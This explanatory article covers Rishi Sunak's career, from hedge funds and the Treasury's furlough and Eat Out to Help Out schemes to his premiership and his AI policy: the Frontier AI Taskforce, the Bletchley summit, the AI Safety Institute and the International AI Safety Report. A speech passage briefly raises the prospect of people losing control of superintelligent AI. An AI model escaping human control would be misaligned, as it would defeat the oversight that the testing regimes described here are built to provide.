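# Rishi Sunak: from finance and the Treasury to Prime Minister and AI adviser

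## How did Rishi Sunak rise from finance to Prime Minister, and how did he lose office?

Rishi Sunak (born 1980) is a British Conservative politician who served as Chancellor of the Exchequer, the UK's finance minister, from February 2020 to July 2022 and as Prime Minister from October 2022 to July 2024. He is still a Member of Parliament (MP). His career matters to AI policy because his government hosted the Bletchley summit of November 2023, a meeting of governments about the risks of frontier AI, and because he now advises Microsoft and Anthropic. "Frontier AI" is the term the British government adopted in 2023 for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

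### Finance and the way into Parliament

At Lincoln College, Oxford, Sunak studied philosophy, politics and economics (PPE), a course that many British ministers have taken. He joined the Conservative Party as a student and graduated in 2001 with a first, the highest class of degree. From 2001 to 2004 he worked as a junior analyst at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. He then went to Stanford University in California on a Fulbright scholarship and finished a Master of Business Administration (MBA) in 2006.

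After Stanford, Sunak went into hedge funds, which pool money from wealthy people and institutions and invest it with fewer restrictions than ordinary funds face. They may borrow to enlarge their positions or bet that a price will fall, and their managers usually keep a share of the profit. He first worked at The Children's Investment Fund Management (TCI), which buys large stakes in a small number of companies and often presses their managers to change course. He was there from September 2006 to November 2009, then joined former colleagues in California at a new firm, Theleme Partners, which launched in October 2010 with $700 million under management. He reported to Patrick Degorce at both firms.

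Sunak then turned to politics. In 2014 he headed a research unit on ethnic minority communities at Policy Exchange, a conservative think tank, and that October the Conservatives of Richmond (Yorks), a rural seat in the north of England, chose him to succeed William Hague, a former party leader. He won the seat in May 2015 by 19,550 votes. A year later he campaigned for Brexit, Britain's departure from the European Union, which his Prime Minister, David Cameron, opposed. He also wrote a paper for another think tank, the Centre for Policy Studies, arguing that Brexit would let Britain create free ports, zones where firms pay no customs duty on imports until the goods move into the rest of the country. As Chancellor he put the idea into practice, naming eight English sites in his Budget of March 2021. In 2017 he had also written a paper on the fragility of the undersea infrastructure on which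 the UK depends.

Theresa May gave Sunak his first government job in January 2018, as Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for Local Government. The post dealt with local councils and was in the lowest of the three main ministerial ranks. Sunak voted for May's Brexit agreement all three times, but she could not get it through Parliament and resigned. He backed Boris Johnson early in the contest to replace her, in an article he wrote with two fellow MPs, Robert Jenrick and Oliver Dowden. In July 2019 Johnson made him Chief Secretary to the Treasury, the Chancellor's deputy, who negotiates other departments' budgets and attends the cabinet, the weekly meeting of senior ministers.

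Sunak's superior at the Treasury was the Chancellor, Sajid Javid. The Chancellor heads the Treasury, which controls tax and public spending, and so has more power to obstruct a Prime Minister than any other colleague. Johnson and his chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, wanted more control over the department. On 13 February 2020 Johnson offered to keep Javid as Chancellor if he dismissed all his advisers and accepted replacements chosen by 10 Downing Street, the Prime Minister's office. Javid resigned, saying that "no self-respecting minister would accept those terms". The same day, Johnson promoted Sunak, who was 39 and had been an MP for less than five years, to replace him. Some commentators saw the appointment as the end of the Treasury's independence.

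### The furlough scheme

Within five weeks of becoming Chancellor, Sunak was designing the largest peacetime intervention in the British labour market. On 17 March 2020 he announced £330 billion of emergency support for businesses. On 20 March, three days before the first Covid-19 lockdown, he announced the Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme, commonly known as furlough, which was unlike anything a British government had run before.

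A restaurant that had to close in April 2020 could keep a waiter earning £2,000 a month on its books and claim 80% of the wage, £1,600, from HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority. It had to pass on the full £1,600 and could choose to add the other £400. A cap of £2,500 a month limited the grant for anyone earning more than £3,125. At first the waiter could not do any work for the restaurant, but from July 2020 part-time work was allowed, and the state paid only for the hours not worked. The state also reduced its share as the economy reopened. In October 2020 it paid 60%, or £1,200 for a waiter with no hours, and the restaurant had to add £400. Sunak restored the 80% when a second lockdown began in November.

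The argument for paying workers through their employers, instead of simply raising unemployment benefit, was that it would help the economy restart afterwards. A closing submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), the public inquiry into the handling of the pandemic, stressed that government had deliberately suppressed economic activity, and that support must not slow the recovery once restrictions eased. Waiters who still had an employer could start again the day the restaurant opened, so they didn't need to look for work and the restaurant didn't need to recruit.

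The furlough scheme supported 11.7 million jobs at 1.3 million employers, which claimed £70 billion, according to the government's *The Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme final evaluation*. HMRC's *Error and fraud in the COVID-19 schemes* (2023) puts the net cost after voluntary repayments at £69.2 billion, or roughly £5,900 a job. The number of jobs on furlough peaked at 8.9 million in May 2020. The scheme still covered 1.16 million jobs when it closed on 30 September 2021, according to HMRC's *Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme statistics* (2021).

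The National Audit Office's *Delivery of employment support schemes in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) concluded that furlough and the parallel grants for the self-employed had met their main aim of protecting jobs and businesses. But it also found that £1.5 billion, about 2% of the total, went to firms that said they would not have cut jobs or closed without the support, and whose income had held steady or risen. These firms claimed for 354,000 jobs. The true share may well be higher, since the estimate relies on what firms said about themselves.

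Other people needed help and got none, including an estimated 100,000 who had started a new job too late to qualify, according to the Institute for Employment Studies. Sunak extended the scheme repeatedly, often close to its end date, and employers had sometimes already acted on their plans for its end. The BBC's *Covid inquiry hears impact on firms and staff* quotes a woman from Northern Ireland whose husband lost his job shortly before one such deadline and had already gone when the extension came.

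Sunak defended the design before the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in December 2025. He accepted that the Treasury had known it would not get everything right at once, but said that "speed was paramount", according to the news report *Furlough not perfect but prevented mass unemployment, Sunak says*. He also said he was proud of how well living standards had held up among the most vulnerable. The Inquiry has not yet reported its findings on the economic response. Its seventh report, *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026), came out on 19 November 2026, and the last is due by summer 2027, according to the timetable in its *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*.

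### Eat Out to Help Out

Sunak's other famous scheme, Eat Out to Help Out, was tiny by comparison but has done his reputation more harm. On the thirteen Mondays, Tuesdays and Wednesdays between 3 and 31 August 2020, it took half off the price of food and soft drinks in participating cafes, pubs and restaurants, up to £10 a person. The businesses claimed the discount back from HMRC. HMRC put the net cost at £840 million, spread over about 160 million meals, or a little over £5 a meal.

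The Treasury devised the scheme in May and June 2020 because ministers and officials feared widespread unemployment if people did not start spending again where the rules allowed it, according to its evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026). The scheme's effect on jobs is hard to isolate. The government partly credited the discount for a fall in the share of hospitality and leisure workers on furlough, from over 80% in May to under 30% by mid-August. But much of that fall would have happened anyway, because restaurants in England had reopened in early July and Sunak had cut value-added tax for the sector at the same time.

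The scheme became notorious because of concerns that it had spread the virus. Neither the chief scientific advisers nor the health secretary, Matt Hancock, knew of it before Sunak announced it on 8 July, according to The Irish News' *Eat Out to Help Out protected workers from ‘devastating’ job losses* (2023). Sir Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, is said to have privately called it "eat out to help out the virus", and Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the Inquiry it was "highly likely" to have contributed to deaths. The economist Thiemo Fetzer compared areas with high and low take-up and found that the scheme had contributed to a rise in infections. Johnson later acknowledged that it had increased infections, but Sunak rejected this.

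In November 2025 the Inquiry agreed with the advisers about how ministers had made the decision. Its report on decision-making at the centre of government found that the scheme was "devised in the absence of any scientific advice" and had undermined public health messaging, the BBC reported.

Sunak had defended the scheme two years earlier, while Prime Minister. Dunton (2023), in *Sunak says expert advice ‘not needed’ for Eat Out to Help Out*, reported that he told the Inquiry ministers had already approved the reopening of restaurants as safe and the discount changed none of the guidance. He added that the advisers had "ample opportunity" to object once they knew, and they did have nearly four weeks between the announcement and the first discounted meal. But the judgement that restaurants could open safely assumed some level of custom, which the subsidy was meant to raise. Whether it was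 still safe with more customers was a question for epidemiologists, and nobody asked them while the scheme was being designed.

### What the fraud reviews found

Both schemes lost money to fraud and error, though the furlough loss was smaller than HMRC had first estimated. After auditing random samples of furlough claims, HMRC put the final figure at £3.5 billion, or 5.1% of spending, with a range from 3.0% to 7.8%. The most common abuse was employers claiming for staff who were working, and it was worst in the first four months, when the rules forbade any work. The auditors found very little organised crime. The estimate for Eat Out to Help Out is £71 million, or 8.5%, based on evidence that HMRC grades as "mild".

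The next government appointed Tom Hayhoe as Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner. His final report, HM Treasury's *Pursuing Recoveries and Preventing Reoccurrence* (2025), estimates that the state lost £10.9 billion to fraud and error across all pandemic spending and has recovered £1.8 billion. The schemes run by HMRC, which already held tax records on the people it was paying, did rather well. They account for £5.0 billion of the losses but £1.3 billion of the recoveries, and automatic checks stopped another £430 million from being paid out.

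Hayhoe criticised Bounce Back Loans, another of Sunak's schemes, much more strongly. Banks lent small businesses £46.5 billion with a full state guarantee, so they had little reason to chase fraudsters. Applicants certified their own turnover. The scheme opened within two weeks of Sunak proposing it to the business department, and officials thought it so risky that they asked for a formal ministerial instruction before going ahead. Fraud and error in the scheme are estimated at up to £2.8 billion.

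Sunak defends his record on fraud as he does furlough's other flaws, by arguing that speed mattered more than precision: "We could not let perfect be the enemy of the good." Hayhoe accepts much of this, and agrees that the need for a rapid response justified some of the risk. But he criticises officials for doing little to tighten the loan scheme in the months after launch, when they could have. Work on a full fraud risk assessment began only in October 2020, five months in, and banks had already paid out most of the money before checks for duplicate loans started. The need for speed is a poor excuse for delays that lasted into the autumn. HM Treasury's *Government Response to the Final Report of the Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner* (2026), published in June, repeats the £10.9 billion estimate, warns that actual losses are probably higher, and promises a panel to oversee further recovery.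 A new law gives the state twelve years instead of six to bring civil claims.

### From resignation to Downing Street

Early in the pandemic Sunak was one of the most popular politicians in the country, but by the spring of 2022 he had lost much of that popularity. Prices were rising fast, and in April the police fined him and Johnson for breaking lockdown rules at a gathering in Downing Street, part of the scandal known as Partygate. In May he announced £15 billion of help with household bills and a £5 billion windfall tax on energy companies to pay for part of it.

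Sunak broke with Johnson on 5 July 2022, after Downing Street gave shifting accounts of what the Prime Minister had known about allegations of sexual misconduct against Chris Pincher, an MP whom Johnson had appointed to a government post. Javid, by then health secretary, resigned, and Sunak followed within minutes. Sixty more Conservative MPs gave up government or party posts over the next days, and Johnson announced that he would resign.

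In Britain the Prime Minister is whoever can command a majority in the House of Commons, which in practice means the leader of the largest party. A governing party can therefore change the Prime Minister without a general election. Conservative MPs vote in rounds until two candidates remain, and the party's members then choose between them. Sunak came first among MPs in every round and finished with 137 votes, against 113 for Liz Truss, the foreign secretary. The members chose Truss by 81,326 votes to 60,399. She had promised immediate tax cuts, while Sunak had told members that cutting taxes with borrowed money would push up inflation and interest rates. Some members also held his part in Johnson's fall against him.

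Events soon proved him right. On 23 September Truss's government announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. The pound fell, the government's borrowing costs jumped, and the Bank of England had to intervene to steady the bond market. Truss announced her resignation on 20 October. This time the party required each candidate to have the backing of 100 MPs. Johnson decided not to stand, Penny Mordaunt withdrew just before the deadline, and Sunak became leader on 24 October without a vote by the members. He took office the next day at 42, the youngest Prime Minister since 1812 and the first of Asian descent. His critics in the party kept reminding him that he had won neither a members' ballot nor a general election to get there.

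### Five priorities and their outcomes

On 4 January 2023 Sunak set out five priorities and invited the public to judge him by them. He chose targets that people could check against official statistics.

| Priority | Starting point | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Halve inflation during 2023 | 10.7% in the last quarter of 2022 | 4.2% in the last quarter of 2023; 2.0% in May 2024 |
| Grow the economy | Almost no growth in late 2022 | Output fell in the last two quarters of 2023, then grew by about 0.7% in the first quarter of 2024 |
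| Get the national debt falling | About 96% of GDP in May 2023 | 99.8% of GDP in May 2024, on the figures of the time |
| Cut National Health Service waiting lists (England) | 7.2 million cases | Nearly 7.8 million in September 2023; 7.6 million in June 2024 |
| Stop small boats crossing the Channel | About 45,800 arrivals in 2022 | About 29,400 in 2023; about 13,500 in the first half of 2024, a record for those months |

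Sunak fully met his inflation target, the one he had least control over. Energy prices fell from the peak they reached after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the Bank of England, which sets interest rates independently of ministers, raised them to 5.25%. Whether he met the growth target depends on the date used, because the economy was in a shallow recession at the end of 2023 but out of it before the election. The debt pledge rested only on a forecast, since the government's rule required debt to be falling as a share of GDP in five years' time.

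Sunak conceded in February 2024 that he had failed on waiting lists, and partly blamed strikes in the health service. His pledge to stop the boats did him the most political damage, because reducing arrivals was not enough to meet it. Arrivals dropped by about a third in 2023, and he could fairly attribute some of that to a returns agreement with Albania. But his main policy was a plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda. The Supreme Court ruled it unlawful in November 2023, Parliament passed a new law to get round the ruling, and no flight had taken anyone there against their will by the time he lost power.

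### The 2024 election and after

Sunak did not have to call an election until the end of 2024, and most people expected one in the autumn. On 22 May he called it for 4 July. His party had done badly in the local elections of 2023 and May 2024, and was about 20 points behind Labour in the polls.

The Conservatives won 121 of the 650 seats, the fewest in their history and down from 365 in 2019. Their vote share fell from 43.6% to 23.7%. Labour, under Keir Starmer, won 411 seats with 33.7% of the vote. Much of the gap in seats was due to the voting system, in which only the candidate with the most votes in each constituency wins a seat. The Conservatives lost more under this system because Reform UK, a party to their right, took 14.3% of the vote, much of it from people who had voted Conservative in 2019. Sunak kept his seat, redrawn as Richmond and Northallerton, by 12,185 votes, but fourteen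 years of Conservative government ended the next day.

Sunak stayed on as party leader until the Conservatives could choose a successor, and so became Leader of the Opposition, the official post held by the head of the largest party outside government. The holder questions the Prime Minister in the Commons every week and appoints a shadow cabinet, whose members each follow one minister's work. He held the post for almost four months. On 2 November 2024 Kemi Badenoch, his shadow housing secretary, won the leadership, and he became a backbench MP again.

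## How did AI become a priority of Sunak's premiership?

Sunak's five priorities of January 2023 did not include AI. That October, he called it "one of the greatest tests of leadership we face" in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). Between those dates, his government stopped treating AI mainly as something for British companies and hospitals to adopt and began to treat it also as a possible danger to humanity. Most of the change came in the seven weeks between 24 April and 12 June.

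### From adoption to safety

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, five weeks after Sunak took office. On 13 February 2023 it showed him a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to write and answer questions. The model was "multimodal", meaning that it could handle images as well as text, and was probably GPT-4, which OpenAI released a month later. Officials recorded the meeting's purpose as the use of AI in public services and did not mention risk, according to the UK government's *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, January to March 2023* (2023).

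On 29 March the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Sunak had created the month before, published a white paper (a statement of planned policy) called *AI regulation: a pro-innovation approach*. Ministers proposed no new regulator and no immediate legislation. Existing regulators would apply five broad principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, to the uses of AI in their own fields. For example, the medicines regulator would oversee a tool that reads scans, and the financial regulator would oversee a model that decides who gets a loan. This approach is sensible for AI built for one job but works less well for a general-purpose model like the one behind ChatGPT, because nobody is responsible for the model itself before a hospital or a bank uses it.

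The Frontier AI Taskforce also began mainly as a way to help Britain build and adopt AI. Ministers announced it in March as the Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models called "foundation models", and gave it £100 million on 24 April. They modelled it on the team that had obtained Britain's Covid-19 vaccines and had it report directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan. The money was for infrastructure and for buying AI for public services, to give Britain "sovereign" capabilities, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. Safety was included largely as a condition of adoption. Donelan said the Taskforce would prioritise it because the public and business would not use systems they did not trust.

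Sunak's diary shows how the subject of his meetings changed. The entries below come from the February log and two later ones, the UK government's *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, April to June 2023* (2023) and *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, July to September 2023*. Officials published the logs months after the meetings, so hindsight may have influenced the wording.

| Date in 2023 | Who met Sunak | Purpose, as officials recorded it |
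|---|---|---|
| 13 February | OpenAI | AI in public services, with a demonstration |
| 4 April | Greylock Partners, a technology investor | Britain as a technology centre, and the future of AI there |
| 24 April | DeepMind | Opportunities and risks of frontier AI, and Britain's role |
| 4 May | Universal Music Group | Creative industries, and what AI means for music |
| 24 May | DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI | Risks and opportunities of frontier AI |
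| 26 May | Alphabet, Google's parent company | The white paper, "regulatory guardrails" and investment |
| 6 September | Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford | International issues and AI safety |

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) about Sunak's job at Microsoft lists all three AI companies at a meeting on 24 April. The committee, known as ACOBA, advised on jobs taken by former ministers. The April date is almost certainly a mistake. The original log describes that day's meeting in the same words but lists only DeepMind. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) about his job at Anthropic records only one meeting with that company, a round table in May. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), which announced the meeting with all three companies on the day it happened, is dated 24 May.

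By then the warnings had become much louder. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google at the start of May to speak freely about the dangers. On 18 May he discussed them with a junior minister, Alex Burghart, according to the Cabinet Office (2023). The American government had moved first. Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies on 4 May, according to the White House (2023).

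On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at Downing Street. In a joint statement they said they had discussed risks from disinformation to "existential threats", meaning threats to the survival of humanity. *Ground zero for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025), citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, reports that after some polite talk about the economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks and asking why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. However, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, did not publish that declaration until 30 May. Sunak may have heard of it early, since the signatures must have been collected before publication, or the sources may have confused the events of two different weeks.

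On 7 June, while Sunak was visiting Washington, the government announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. Five days later, in *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) told an industry audience that the three companies would give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. Nobody explained how this would work. The trade publication Tech Monitor asked all three companies, and only Anthropic replied, with a general expression of support, according to Tech Monitor's report as republished by the New Statesman.

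Sunak also told the audience that the Taskforce's £100 million was more than any other government was spending on AI safety. Ministers had set that money aside in April for infrastructure and procurement. The boast was premature, but the Taskforce soon became a safety body. Later in June Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth to chair it, saying that "we owe it to our children and our grandchildren" to develop AI safely, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. In April Hogarth, an investor, had written in the Financial Times that the race towards "God-like AI" had to slow down. By September the Taskforce had "frontier AI" in its name and mainly tested models for dangerous abilities.

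### The Royal Society speech

Sunak set out his reasoning in full on 26 October, six days before the summit, at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. He spent a fair amount of the speech on AI's opportunities, which he said would have been the easier subject. That morning, at Moorfields Eye Hospital, he had seen a project to build a model that could diagnose blindness from one picture of the eye and also predict heart attacks, strokes and Parkinson's disease. He expected AI to change life as much as electricity or the internet had. But he argued that such changes also bring dangers, and that a government has to be honest about them if it wants the public to accept the benefits.

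Sunak first warned that AI could be misused to make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, and to help criminals with cyber-attacks, fraud, disinformation and child sexual abuse. He then said that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases", people might lose control of AI altogether, through what some call superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. On this second risk, he quoted the Center for AI Safety's declaration that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

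Sunak said the possible threat to humanity from AI was not something to lose sleep over now, and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be so serious and because many of the biggest developers were themselves giving the warning. In the risk assessments published with the speech, officials also found too little evidence to rule out such a threat, according to LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority alongside pandemics and* (2023).

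Sunak then said that only the developers were checking their AI models. They did not always understand what their models might become capable of, he said, and they were competing to build the best ones fastest. He argued that the state should therefore not rely on them "marking their own homework", and that in any case only governments could properly assess a threat to national security.

Sunak said his government would not "rush to regulate" AI, partly because it favoured innovation on principle, and partly because nobody could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". It would instead learn to test models itself, in a new AI Safety Institute. Since AI crosses borders, he would also use the summit to seek an international statement on the risks and a panel of experts modelled on the one that reports on climate change. He had already invited China, and defended the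 decision by arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power.

The international side of Sunak's AI plans was harder than he made it sound. In *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, Heale (2023) quoted James Phillips, a former Downing Street adviser, who wrote that everyone had known what the vaccine team was for, but governments did not even agree that AI was a big risk.

### Does the argument hold together?

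A government can tell people not to worry about an unlikely disaster and still prepare for it. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* (2023), Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a think tank, thought Sunak was right about this and gave Covid as an example. But Gill also thought Sunak had yet to reconcile in practice his optimism about technology with his fear of extreme risks.

Sunak did not want AI companies to judge the safety of their own models, but under his plan they could still decide whether to submit them for testing. He said they had "trusted the UK with privileged access to their models". The new institute would have no legal power to demand a model, or to delay a release if it found something alarming. Sunak described the ultimate goal as an international effort to ensure that systems "are safe before they are released", but testing could not ensure that if developers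 were free to ignore the results.

Sunak's point about understanding also supports only part of his case. It is a good reason to keep detailed technical limits out of law, since they would probably be out of date within a year. But it is a weak argument against requiring companies to tell the government when they train a very powerful model or to let inspectors examine it, because those duties would produce the knowledge he said was missing.

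Sunak could have defended voluntary testing as a practical first step, but he did not. A law would have taken a year or more to pass, and Britain could not easily compel OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind's owner because all three are American. Voluntary access could start at once. Sunak instead spoke of a presumption that would "always" favour innovation, and never said what the institute would have to discover before he would legislate.

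In June he had sounded keener on rules, telling London Tech Week that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. The two speeches are compatible if he meant in June that other countries would agree rules in Britain, and in October only that Britain would not hurry to pass its own. Even so, Gill asked how the country could lead on a global position before it had finished working out its domestic one.

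### Why AI, and why in 2023?

Sunak says his interest in AI began well before ChatGPT. In his London Tech Week speech, he said that as Chancellor he had doubled the number of AI scholarships because he already saw how widely useful the technology would be. He told ACOBA that he had invested in technology companies during his years in finance and had learned about the field while studying at Stanford. He told ACOBA this while explaining why Anthropic might want him for reasons other than his time in office, so he had a strong incentive to stress his earlier career.

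*Sunak at 10* (2026), a biography by the historians Anthony Seldon and Tom Egerton, draws on more than 200 interviews and offers better evidence. According to Eastern Eye's *Historian who analysed seven prime ministers says why Rishi Sunak deserves a*, they write that Sunak noticed as Chancellor that every other G7 country had a separate department for science and technology, and put "huge effort" into creating one when he became Prime Minister. They call him "ferocious" in driving AI forward and rate his understanding of technology above Tony Blair's or David Cameron's. Former ministers and aides tend to be generous about a leader they served, but Sunak did create the department, and he did so before AI safety was a political subject.

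Sunak's background explains why he was enthusiastic about AI, but not why he began to talk about human extinction, which plenty of people with the same background refused to do. Marc Andreessen, whose investment firm met Sunak in April 2023, published an essay that June dismissing the idea that AI would kill everyone.

The labs' warnings fit the timing much better. In the first months after ChatGPT appeared, Sunak's government saw AI as an economic opportunity. The emphasis on safety came in May and June, when the people building the technology began warning publicly that it might be catastrophic. Sunak gave these warnings as his reason in both speeches, and in Perrigo's account he asked the three chief executives about them.

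His advisers seem to have mattered most for what he did next. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who chaired a state agency for high-risk research, advised on setting up the Taskforce from April and later helped to prepare the summit. He had been close to the technology for longer than most people in government. Clarke (2025) reported in *Matt Clifford* that in the summer of 2022 Reid Hoffman, an American investor then on OpenAI's board, asked Clifford after a meeting whether he wanted to "see something cool". Henry de Zoete, the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, led the work on both the summit and the AI Safety Institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. But neither man could have summoned foreign governments to Britain unless the Prime Minister wanted it, and the Cabinet Office told ACOBA that Sunak was the "main driving force" behind the summit.

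A less flattering explanation is ambition, for the country and for himself. Sunak was open about his ambition for the country, arguing at the Royal Society that leading on safe AI would bring jobs and investment to Britain. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, described British policy as dominated by the wish to beat other countries. Others inside and outside Sunak's party shared that wish. In June 2023 Blair and William Hague, Sunak's predecessor as MP for Richmond, put their names to Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues' *A New National Purpose* (2023), a report whose subtitle promised Britain a "world-leading future" through AI.

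Sunak was far behind in the polls and had at most fifteen months left before an election. The New European's *Here's why Rishi Sunak is REALLY talking about the dangers of AI* accused him of building up "Brand Rishi" for his life after Downing Street. He took paid posts at two AI companies in 2025, though ACOBA found no sign that he had acted in office with either in mind. Gill thought that concern for his legacy might explain the rush to hold a summit before Britain had settled its own policy, but added that Sunak should be taken at his word, since a summit on AI was unlikely to win votes. Heale reported that some in Downing Street hoped to gain politically from Sunak's fluency on technology. They may have been right that he looked good on the subject, but he could have given an easier speech if that were all he wanted.

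### Who had Sunak's ear?

Even people who accepted that Sunak was sincere complained that he listened to too few people. Gill noted before the summit that critics were faulting it for a "narrow cast list" and a "doom-laden focus". On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, protested in an open letter to Sunak that the summit was marginalising the workers and communities AI would affect most.

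Critics suspected the big labs of encouraging talk of extinction because it made their products sound powerful and drew attention away from existing harms, such as biased hiring software. They were also wary of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on extinction risk. They thought a small network of people from the movement had won over Downing Street.

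The logs partly support the complaint about access. Between January and September 2023, officials recorded Sunak discussing AI with developers, investors, a record company and the Hoover Institution, but recorded no meetings on the subject with trade unions, consumer groups or civil liberties organisations. His ministers may have consulted more widely, but he heard mostly from the industry.

Ciaran Martin, former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that protects British networks, defended the summit in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He attributed some of the scorn to the British state's poor reputation and argued that the event had moved the world forward on AI safety "for all the carping". A government that wants to examine unreleased models also has to talk to the few companies that own them. Sunak's list of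 dangers gave more space to terrorists and criminals than to superintelligence, and he gave the new institute bias and misinformation to study as well as the extreme risks. The fear of extinction was not only a sales pitch, since Hinton had left his job at Google to talk about it and many of those who signed the declaration were academics with no model to sell.

The labs' influence shows more clearly in the terms of the policy than in its subject. In May they discussed "voluntary actions" with Sunak, in June they promised access on unpublished conditions, and in October he ruled out an early law. Many of the people most worried about extinction wanted a pause instead. In March thousands had signed an open letter asking labs to stop training the most powerful models for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a pause if the labs refused. Sunak took up the concern about extinction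 but never proposed a pause.

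## What did the Bletchley summit and the AI Safety Institute achieve?

At the Bletchley summit, governments that often disagree, including those of the United States and China, accepted in writing that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, but no participant took on a legal obligation. The summit's most lasting result has been the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which by 2026 was finding alarming abilities in new models but still depended on developers to give it access to them.

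### The guests and the quarrel over China

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the estate where Alan Turing and other British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Just over 100 people attended. Kamala Harris represented the United States and Ursula von der Leyen represented the European Commission. Giorgia Meloni of Italy was the only leader of another G7 country to attend. The guests from industry included Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who had founded the AI company xAI that year.

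Sunak's most disputed guest was China, which sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology. Allegations of Chinese spying in Parliament had come out only weeks before. Sunak and James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, both justified the invitation by saying that Britain could not deal with the risks of AI while shutting out a leading AI power, according to HuffPost UK's *China invited to UK AI summit despite Commons spy row*.

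Liz Truss asked Sunak to withdraw China's invitation to the Bletchley summit. *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reported that she thought the Chinese state used technology to oppress its people and saw AI as another means of control, and that no reasonable person could expect it to keep to anything agreed at the summit. She also pointed out that ministers were already removing the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G network, and wanted them to apply the same caution here. Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who also wanted a tougher policy on China, worried that it would watch what everyone else was doing and then go its own way, but he still thought it better to have China in the conversation from the start.

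Sunak partly met the objections by inviting China only to the first day and keeping the second for like-minded governments. UKTN (2023) reported that he admitted he could not be certain China would keep its word. But Truss's point about trust mattered less because the Bletchley Declaration contained very few commitments that China or any other signatory could break.

### What the governments agreed

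Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Declaration, and New Zealand joined a year later. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) contains a strong warning, but its promises are weak. The signatories agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to work together to identify these risks, to support an international network of safety research and to keep talking, starting with another meeting in 2024.

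The Declaration left everything else to each country or company. Governments would write their own policies, which "may differ based on national circumstances". They agreed that developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but only encouraged them to be open about how they planned to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The Declaration does not set up inspections or penalties, or limit what anyone may build.

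*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023) presented the Bletchley Declaration as the first "shared understanding of the risks". It was the first such statement to carry both American and Chinese signatures, but the understanding was fairly limited. Ciaran Martin, who attended the first day, wrote in his essay for the Blavatnik School of Government that a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" ran through the discussions. Some guests feared extinction, while others, prominently Meta's delegation, thought the dangers were small compared with the benefits. A third group, including Martin, saw a series of separate and manageable security problems. All three groups could accept the Declaration's wording.

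On the summit's second day, ten countries and the European Union met the leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, to discuss pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before its developer releases it. Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" to test new models together before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the official statement of what they agreed, is more cautiously worded. The participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests, and governments planned to invest in their own testers "depending on their circumstances". No company promised to submit a particular model, wait for the results or act on them. Sunak separately welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had, but gave no terms.

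Governments recognised in the statement that they had a growing role in seeing that outsiders test the models "developed within their countries", and this passage became important three years later. Since American companies develop most of the leading models, it gave the US government a better claim than the British government to decide who examined them. Other governments kept the right to protect their citizens from models in use on their territory, but they gained no right to see a model before it came into use.

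### Bengio's report and the evening with Musk

The countries at Bletchley also agreed to a "State of the Science" report on advanced AI, now called the International AI Safety Report. It is modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, as Sunak had proposed the week before. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for helping to create modern AI, agreed to chair it, and AISI supplied the staff. The report summarises existing research and does not recommend policies, so governments that disagree about regulation can all support it. It has kept closer to the original plan than most of the summit's other results, with an interim version in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

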